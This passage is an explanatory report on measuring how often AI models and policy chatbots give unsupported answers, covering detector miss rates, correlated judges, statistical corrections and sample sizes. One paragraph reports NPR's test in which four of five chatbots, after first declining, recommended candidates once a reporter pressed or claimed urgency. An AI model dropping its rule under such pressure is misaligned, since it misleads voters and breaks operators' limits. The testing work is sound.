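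Testers also tend to ask harder questions than ordinary users do. They look for rules with exceptions and for subjects where a mistake would have serious consequences. The next table uses invented figures for an assistant that answers simple questions well but does poorly on those that depend on a person's circumstances.

| | Error rate | Share of real questions | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
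| Simple questions | 2% | 90% | 20% |
| Questions that depend on circumstances | 25% | 10% | 80% |
| Overall error rate | | 4.3% | 20.4% |

The operator would report an error rate of 4.3% and the tester 20.4% for the same assistant, and both would have counted correctly. If the tester published an error rate for each kind of question and the operator published each kind's share of its traffic, anyone could calculate the error rate that users experience.

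The task also had a large effect on accuracy in the election tests. The Washington Post reviewed 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports that the chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and that 22% of the districts they did find were wrong. They therefore gave the correct district about 41% of the time, compared with 86% accuracy on the voting questions in IFPG's October data. The two tests used different chatbots, but matching an address to a district is also harder than stating a deadline.

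Some testers go further and keep pressing an assistant until it breaks a rule. NPR separately asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but four produced lists of candidates after two or three prompts, often once the reporter claimed to be in a hurry. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic, using data that only an operator has, reported that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of Claude's US conversations in one week of September, or 100 in every million. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued that a rule against recommending candidates has to work every time. NPR's test shows that the rule can fail and Anthropic's figure shows that few users ask, but the share of those users who get a recommendation is still unknown.

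Operators and outsiders sometimes report different results for reasons other than hard questions. In New York, the two sides disagreed about the same traffic because the technology office chose a denominator that made the results look better. GDS, by contrast, counts incomplete answers as inaccurate, so it reports more errors than it would if it counted only false statements. Some testers also choose common questions, as LITRG did, and GDS lists tax among the three subjects that users of GOV.UK Chat ask about most.

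## How many fabricated answers get past the checks

A company deciding whether to launch an assistant needs an estimate of its residual error rate, the share of answers reaching customers that are unsupported. A detector's miss rate doesn't give this figure directly. The example detector from the beginning misses 20% of unsupported answers, but only 10 of the 865 answers it lets through, or 1.2%, are unsupported.

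### From miss rate to residual error rate

Suppose a share *b* of answers is unsupported, and the detector has miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*. It releases *bm* unsupported answers and (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) supported ones, so the residual error rate is:

*r* = *bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

The table applies this to three detectors at an assumed base rate of 5%. The rates for the bank's judge are based on the corrected staff labels, and those for the other two detectors come from An and colleagues' test of Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks (ARc).

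| Check | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Answers held back | Unsupported answers released, per 1,000 written | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50 | 5.0% |
| The bank's GPT-5.5 judge | 17% | 19% | 22% | 8 | 1.1% |
| MiniCheck | 35% | 16% | 18% | 17 | 2.1% |
| ARc | 1.8% | 85% | 86% | 1 | 0.6% |

These figures are illustrations, and only detectors from the same test are directly comparable. The bank's judge checked real answers about a referral programme and also flagged broken response rules, while MiniCheck and ARc checked altered answers to public questions. On ARc's test, SelfCheckGPT would leave 1.3% and hold back 17%, slightly better than MiniCheck on both measures. A single Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge would leave 0.9% and hold back 66%.

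The last column also leaves out what happens to customers whose answers the software holds back. Suppose they all go to staff, who are wrong 2% of the time. With ARc, customers would then get about 18 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, 17 of them from staff. The bank's judge would let through more of the assistant's errors but send far fewer customers to staff, so the total would be about 13.

When an answer passes a check, its odds of being unsupported change by a factor of *m*/(1 − *f*), whatever the base rate. That factor is 0.21 for the bank's judge, 0.41 for MiniCheck and 0.12 for ARc. Reducing the unsupported share from 5% of all answers to 0.1% of those that pass would take a factor of about 0.02. The bank's judge could reach that only by missing no more than 1.5% of unsupported answers while keeping its false-alarm rate the same. With its actual miss rate, it could get down to 0.1%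 only if the assistant's base rate were already below about 0.5%.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

The formula assumes that the detector misses the assistant's fabrications as often as it missed the errors in the test. ARc's result is especially sensitive to this assumption because ARc releases so few good answers. The 95% confidence interval for its miss rate, 0.6% to 5%, corresponds to a residual rate of 0.2% to 1.7%. ARc may also miss a model's own fabrications more often than it missed the altered answers in the test. If it missed 10% of these fabrications, 3.4% of the released answers would be unsupported, more than with MiniCheck at its measured rates.

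The detector may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer. If the assistant applies the shop's 30-day refund limit to exchanges because it misread the policy, a judge built on a similar model may misread it the same way. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a review of AI systems that work with data, notes that models from different providers make correlated errors and that judges prefer their own output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among accurate models and among those that share a developer or base architecture. Better models could therefore make fewer errors, but other models could miss a larger share of them. If the bank's judge missed half of a particular assistant's fabrications instead of 17%, the residual rate would be 3.2%.

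Finally, the policy source may be wrong. If 1% of the released answers faithfully repeat an outdated page, the share of wrong answers among those that get past the bank's judge rises from 1.1% to about 2.1%. A better detector can't reduce that extra percentage point, and it may block an answer that correctly states the new rule because the old page contradicts it.

### Why a second check helps less than expected

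Two detectors that each miss 20% of unsupported answers would together miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if their misses were independent. The combined miss rate is usually higher because some fabrications are harder to spot than others, and both detectors tend to miss those.

Suppose that 4 of every 100 fabrications get past every detector, perhaps because they differ from the policy by one condition, and that each detector also misses a random sixth of the other 96. Each then misses 4 + 16 = 20, as before. Together, the two miss the 4 difficult ones and about 2.7 of the others, or 6.7%. A third detector of the same kind would reduce this to 4.4%, compared with 0.8% if all three were independent. Adding more detectors would not bring it below 4%.

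The general formula for two detectors with the same miss rate *m* is:

share missed by both = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two detectors' misses, from 0 for independent detectors to 1 for identical ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) suggests how large it may be. When ten openly available judge models chose the better of two answers, they provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.21. With that correlation, the two detectors would both miss 7.4% of fabrications. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, which would raise the joint miss rate to about 10%.

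The second detector also adds false alarms. If 5% of answers are fabricated and each detector wrongly flags 10% of supported answers, independently of the other, the pair holds back about 23% of all answers. The residual rate falls from 1.2% with one detector to 0.5% with two. A company that assumed the detectors miss fabricated answers independently would expect 0.3%.

Using a different model or prompt doesn't reliably prevent judges from making the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that neither explained the shared errors well. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges was equivalent to about two independent ones and was not meaningfully better than its best member. Adding judges beyond the fifth barely helped, and giving some judges' votes more weight didn't help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with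 a cheaper, faster kind of judge. The two kinds tended to be wrong on the same cases, so sending cases from one to the other helped little.

None of these panels checked answers against company policy, where the correlation could be higher or lower. A company can measure the correlation by running both detectors on the same labelled answers and counting the fabrications that both miss. A lookup that compares amounts and dates with the policy may be a more useful second check than another language model, because the lookup makes different mistakes.

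### Errors per claim, per answer and on average

An error rate is hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it counts claims or answers. If 1% of claims are unsupported, each answer contains five claims, and errors are independent, about 4.9% of answers (1 − 0.99⁵) contain at least one unsupported claim. The figure would be 5% if no answer contained more than one error, and 1% if every answer were either entirely right or entirely invented.

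In practice, errors cluster somewhat within replies. The replies from the bank's staff contained about three factual claims each, and 74.8% of the claims had full support. If errors were independent, roughly 40% of replies would have had no unsupported claims, but the actual figure was at least 54.8%. Part of the difference is because replies varied in length. A company therefore can't reliably convert a rate per claim into a rate per answer and should measure the rate per answer directly.

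Average scores can hide even more. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) simulated several months of email at four workplaces and had two AI search systems answer 100 questions about it. GPT-5.4 scored each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 1, based on how well the retrieved emails supported its claims. The average for each combination of system and workplace was between 0.88 and 0.93.

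An average score of 0.93 could come from different sets of answers. If the score is the share of claims with support, every answer might contain 14 claims, one of them invented, so that 100% of answers contain a fabrication. The same average could come from 93 answers that are fully supported and seven that are completely made up, in which case only 7% of answers contain a fabrication.

*WINSYN*'s overall score makes fabrications even harder to see because faithfulness counts for only 15% of it. One invented rule among ten claims would lower the faithfulness score by 0.1, and that alone would lower the overall score by 0.015. The two systems' overall scores differed by up to 0.11 on the same emails. A company choosing by overall score could easily pick an assistant that invents more rules but gives fuller answers.

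The 0.93 may also be too high for a policy assistant. GPT-5.4 both wrote and judged the answers, so it may have missed the kinds of errors it tends to make. Every question had an answer in the emails, so the test didn't measure what the systems do when the answer is missing. Sutradhar and colleagues built *WINSYN* to compare workplace search systems, and averages are reasonable for that purpose. But a company that wants a fabrication rate needs the number of answers with at least one unsupported claim.

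### Estimating the true rate from an imperfect judge

A company can run a judge on all of its assistant's answers, but the share the judge flags isn't the share that are unsupported. The example detector flags 13.5% of answers when only 5% are unsupported. Its flag rate *p* combines correct flags and false alarms:

*p* = *bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*

Here *d* is the detection rate. Solving for the base rate gives:

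*b* = (*p* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

For the example detector, this is (13.5 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and shows that raw judge scores overstate the error rate when errors are rare and understate it when errors are common. For the example detector, the two biases cancel out at a base rate of one third.

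The correction produces an impossible negative rate on the bank's figures. Stoianov and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 flagged 8.6% of the deployed model's answers in the offline test. On the staff-labelled answers, its corrected detection rate was 83.2% and its corrected false-alarm rate was 19.3%. The resulting estimate is (8.6 − 19.3) / (83.2 − 19.3), or about −17%.

A negative share of unsupported answers is impossible. The calculation produces one because the judge's false-alarm rate was much lower in the offline test, at most about 9%. The next table shows the base rate under other false-alarm rates, assuming the judge still caught 83.2% of faulty answers.

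| False-alarm rate in the offline test | Estimated share of faulty answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.3% |
| 2% | 8.1% |
| 5% | 4.6% |
| 8% | 0.8% |

The 8.6% flag rate is therefore consistent with almost any true rate from zero to 10%. The only way to narrow that range would be to have staff label a sample of the same answers.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) set negative estimates to zero when using GPT-5.4 to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. Its classifier had a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so a flag rate slightly below that could easily be chance. For the bank, reporting zero would hide that the judge's measured error rates don't fit the new answers.

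Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the base rate changes, as long as the judge's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much those rates can depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by *d* − *f*, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology exam questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and only 0.09 for those from another, Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models gave a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the less accurate one. A company that replaces the model behind its assistant should therefore measure its judge's rates again.

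The correction also divides by J, so a smaller J magnifies any error in the flag rate or false-alarm rate more. In the tests above, J was 0.64 for the bank's judge and 0.13 for ARc, so correcting ARc's flag rate would magnify such errors nearly eightfold. This makes ARc a poor tool for estimating how many answers are unsupported, though it can be useful for deciding which answers to send.

### Combining judge verdicts with staff labels

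The company still needs staff labels to measure its judge, so it could also use them to estimate the error rate directly. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the labels alone. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on supported and unsupported answers must be about 96% accurate when the base rate is 5%, and 99% when it is 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier set of comparisons.

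In prediction-powered inference (PPI), staff instead label a random sample of answers, and the judge checks every answer. PPI then corrects the judge's overall flag rate by the average difference between the staff and judge results on the sample. Suppose staff find that 5% of the sample is unsupported, while the judge flags 15% of the sample and 13.5% of all answers. The judge's rate on the sample is 10 percentage points higher than the staff's, so PPI subtracts 10 points from 13.5% and estimates that 3.5% of all answers are unsupported.

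This amounts to lowering the staff's 5% by 1.5 percentage points because the sample contained more suspicious answers than usual. If the judge isn't very accurate, the full adjustment adds more noise than it removes. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a factor chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. For the example detector, the factor is about 0.28, which gives an estimate of 4.6%.

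*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents the Rogan-Gladen correction and PPI side by side. The next table compares the methods for the example detector, assuming a true base rate of 5%, with the judge checking 10,000 answers and staff labelling a random sample of 300.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±5.0 percentage points |
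| PPI | ±3.6 points |
| Staff labels alone | ±2.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.2 points |

Two of the three methods that use the judge give less precise estimates than the labelled answers alone. The third, PPI++, improves precision about as much as labelling another 70 answers would, which is worthwhile because the judge's verdicts are cheap. The judge's raw flag rate of 13.5% would have a very small margin of error, but it is the wrong value.

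PPI needs labels from the same mix of answers that the company wants to measure. Lee and colleagues found that its estimate is biased if the labelled set has a different base rate, for example because staff chose answers that looked doubtful. The Rogan-Gladen correction can use such a set, provided the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled answers as on the answers being measured. When most answers are supported, most of the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from the false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues' rule therefore recommends labelling four or five supported answers for each unsupported one for the example detector.

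Other recent methods relax some of these requirements. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the assistant's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, by finding the values that best fit a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one. It still assumes that both sets come from the same mix of answers, so it would not fix the bank's calculation. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most PPI methods also assume that earlier results don't influence which answers people label next. It extends PPI to model rankings where earlier results do influence that choice.

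All these methods treat the human labels as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the labels are wrong, the company is measuring how often the judge agrees with its staff rather than how often the judge is right. A company that knows its staff's error rates can correct for them, but only if staff and judge make mistakes independently. Both could easily miss an invented deadline that matches a number elsewhere in the policy, and the corrected estimate would then be too low.

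### How many answers to review

The simplest evidence that few fabricated answers get past the checks is a random sample of released answers in which staff find none. If a fraction *r* of released answers are fabricated, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on *r* of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three.

| Errors found | Upper limit on the rate | Answers needed to show less than 1% | Answers needed to show less than 0.1% |
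|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 | 6,300 |

At three minutes per answer, checking 3,000 answers would take 150 hours. The assistant's true error rate also has to be well below 0.1% for it to be likely to pass. At a true rate of 0.05%, a sample of 3,000 would contain no errors only about 22% of the time.

Few published tests are large enough to support such a claim. LinkedIn's rate of under 0.1% came from 100 support interactions, and finding no errors in a sample that size shows only that the rate is likely below 3%. The bank's review of 722 conversation segments could not have shown a rate below 0.4% even if the assessors had found no critical errors. The 13,615 consultations they assessed after launch would have been enough, but the published figure covers every kind of consultation error, not just unsupported claims.

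The rule of three also assumes that answers are independent. If a third of the sampled questions are about the same refund deadline, those 1,000 answers mostly test one policy rule. To show a rate below 0.1% on each of ten subjects, the company would need 3,000 answers on each.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more as unsupported answers become rarer. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of unsupported answers and wrongly reject 1% of supported ones. If the true rate of unsupported answers is 0.1%, they would report about 1.1%, and nearly all the reported errors would be false alarms. The company would need someone to recheck each reported error, which would remove the false alarms but would not find the 10% of unsupported answers that the reviewers missed.

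### What "under 1%" means in an advertisement

Vendors of customer-service assistants sometimes advertise error rates that appear to meet these requirements. Amit RG (2026), in *Ungrounded AI hallucinates in 15–30% of customer service responses*, claims a rate below 1% for Richpanel, the company he founded. He gives the following approximate rates as the company adds each layer of protection.

| System | Advertised hallucination rate |
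|---|---|
| Language model alone | 15–30% |
| With retrieval | 5–10% |
| With a second model checking every reply | 2–4% |
| With fixed limits on refunds and other actions | 1–2% |
| With handoff to a person | Under 1% |

The drop from 7.5% to 3% from adding the second model is plausible, because it corresponds to an odds factor of 0.38, close to MiniCheck's 0.41. Richpanel also defines hallucination strictly, counting any claim that can't be traced to a retrieved source, even if the claim is true.

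But the figure below 1% comes from the checking model itself. The article's methodology section defines it as the share of live replies that this model flags as hallucinated after its own review. Any fabrication the model misses counts as a sound reply, and a model that never flagged anything would produce a rate of 0%. If the example detector rechecked the 865 answers it had released, it would probably pass most of the 10 unsupported ones again, giving a rate well below the true 1.2%.

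RG argues that the layers work because each fails "in a different direction". By default, Richpanel checks answers with a different model from the one that writes them. This is sensible, but the studies of judge panels found that different models still share many errors. The article gives no figure for how often its layers fail together.

It also cites customer satisfaction as proof. One client's assistant sent 4,881 replies in 42 days and averaged 4.43 out of 5 across 185 ratings. RG reasons that a hallucination rate of 5% to 10% would have shown up in those ratings. But customers can be just as satisfied with an invented rule, especially one in their favour.

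Before launch, Richpanel tests its assistant on 1,000 to 10,000 of the client's past support requests and requires 95% to 99% accuracy. A language model scores the replies, and the client's staff review all of its low-confidence scores and 10% of its high-confidence ones. This test is closer to what a buyer needs, but staff would not review most of the wrong scores given with high confidence, and 95% accuracy allows a 5% error rate, far above 1%.

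A buyer can test the advertised rate without the vendor's data by having staff check a random sample of released replies against the full policy. Finding no unsupported claims in 300 replies would be reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%. At three minutes per reply, the check would take about 15 hours. The buyer should also ask what share of questions the assistant answered, since a system can lower its error rate to almost any level by handing enough customers to staff.
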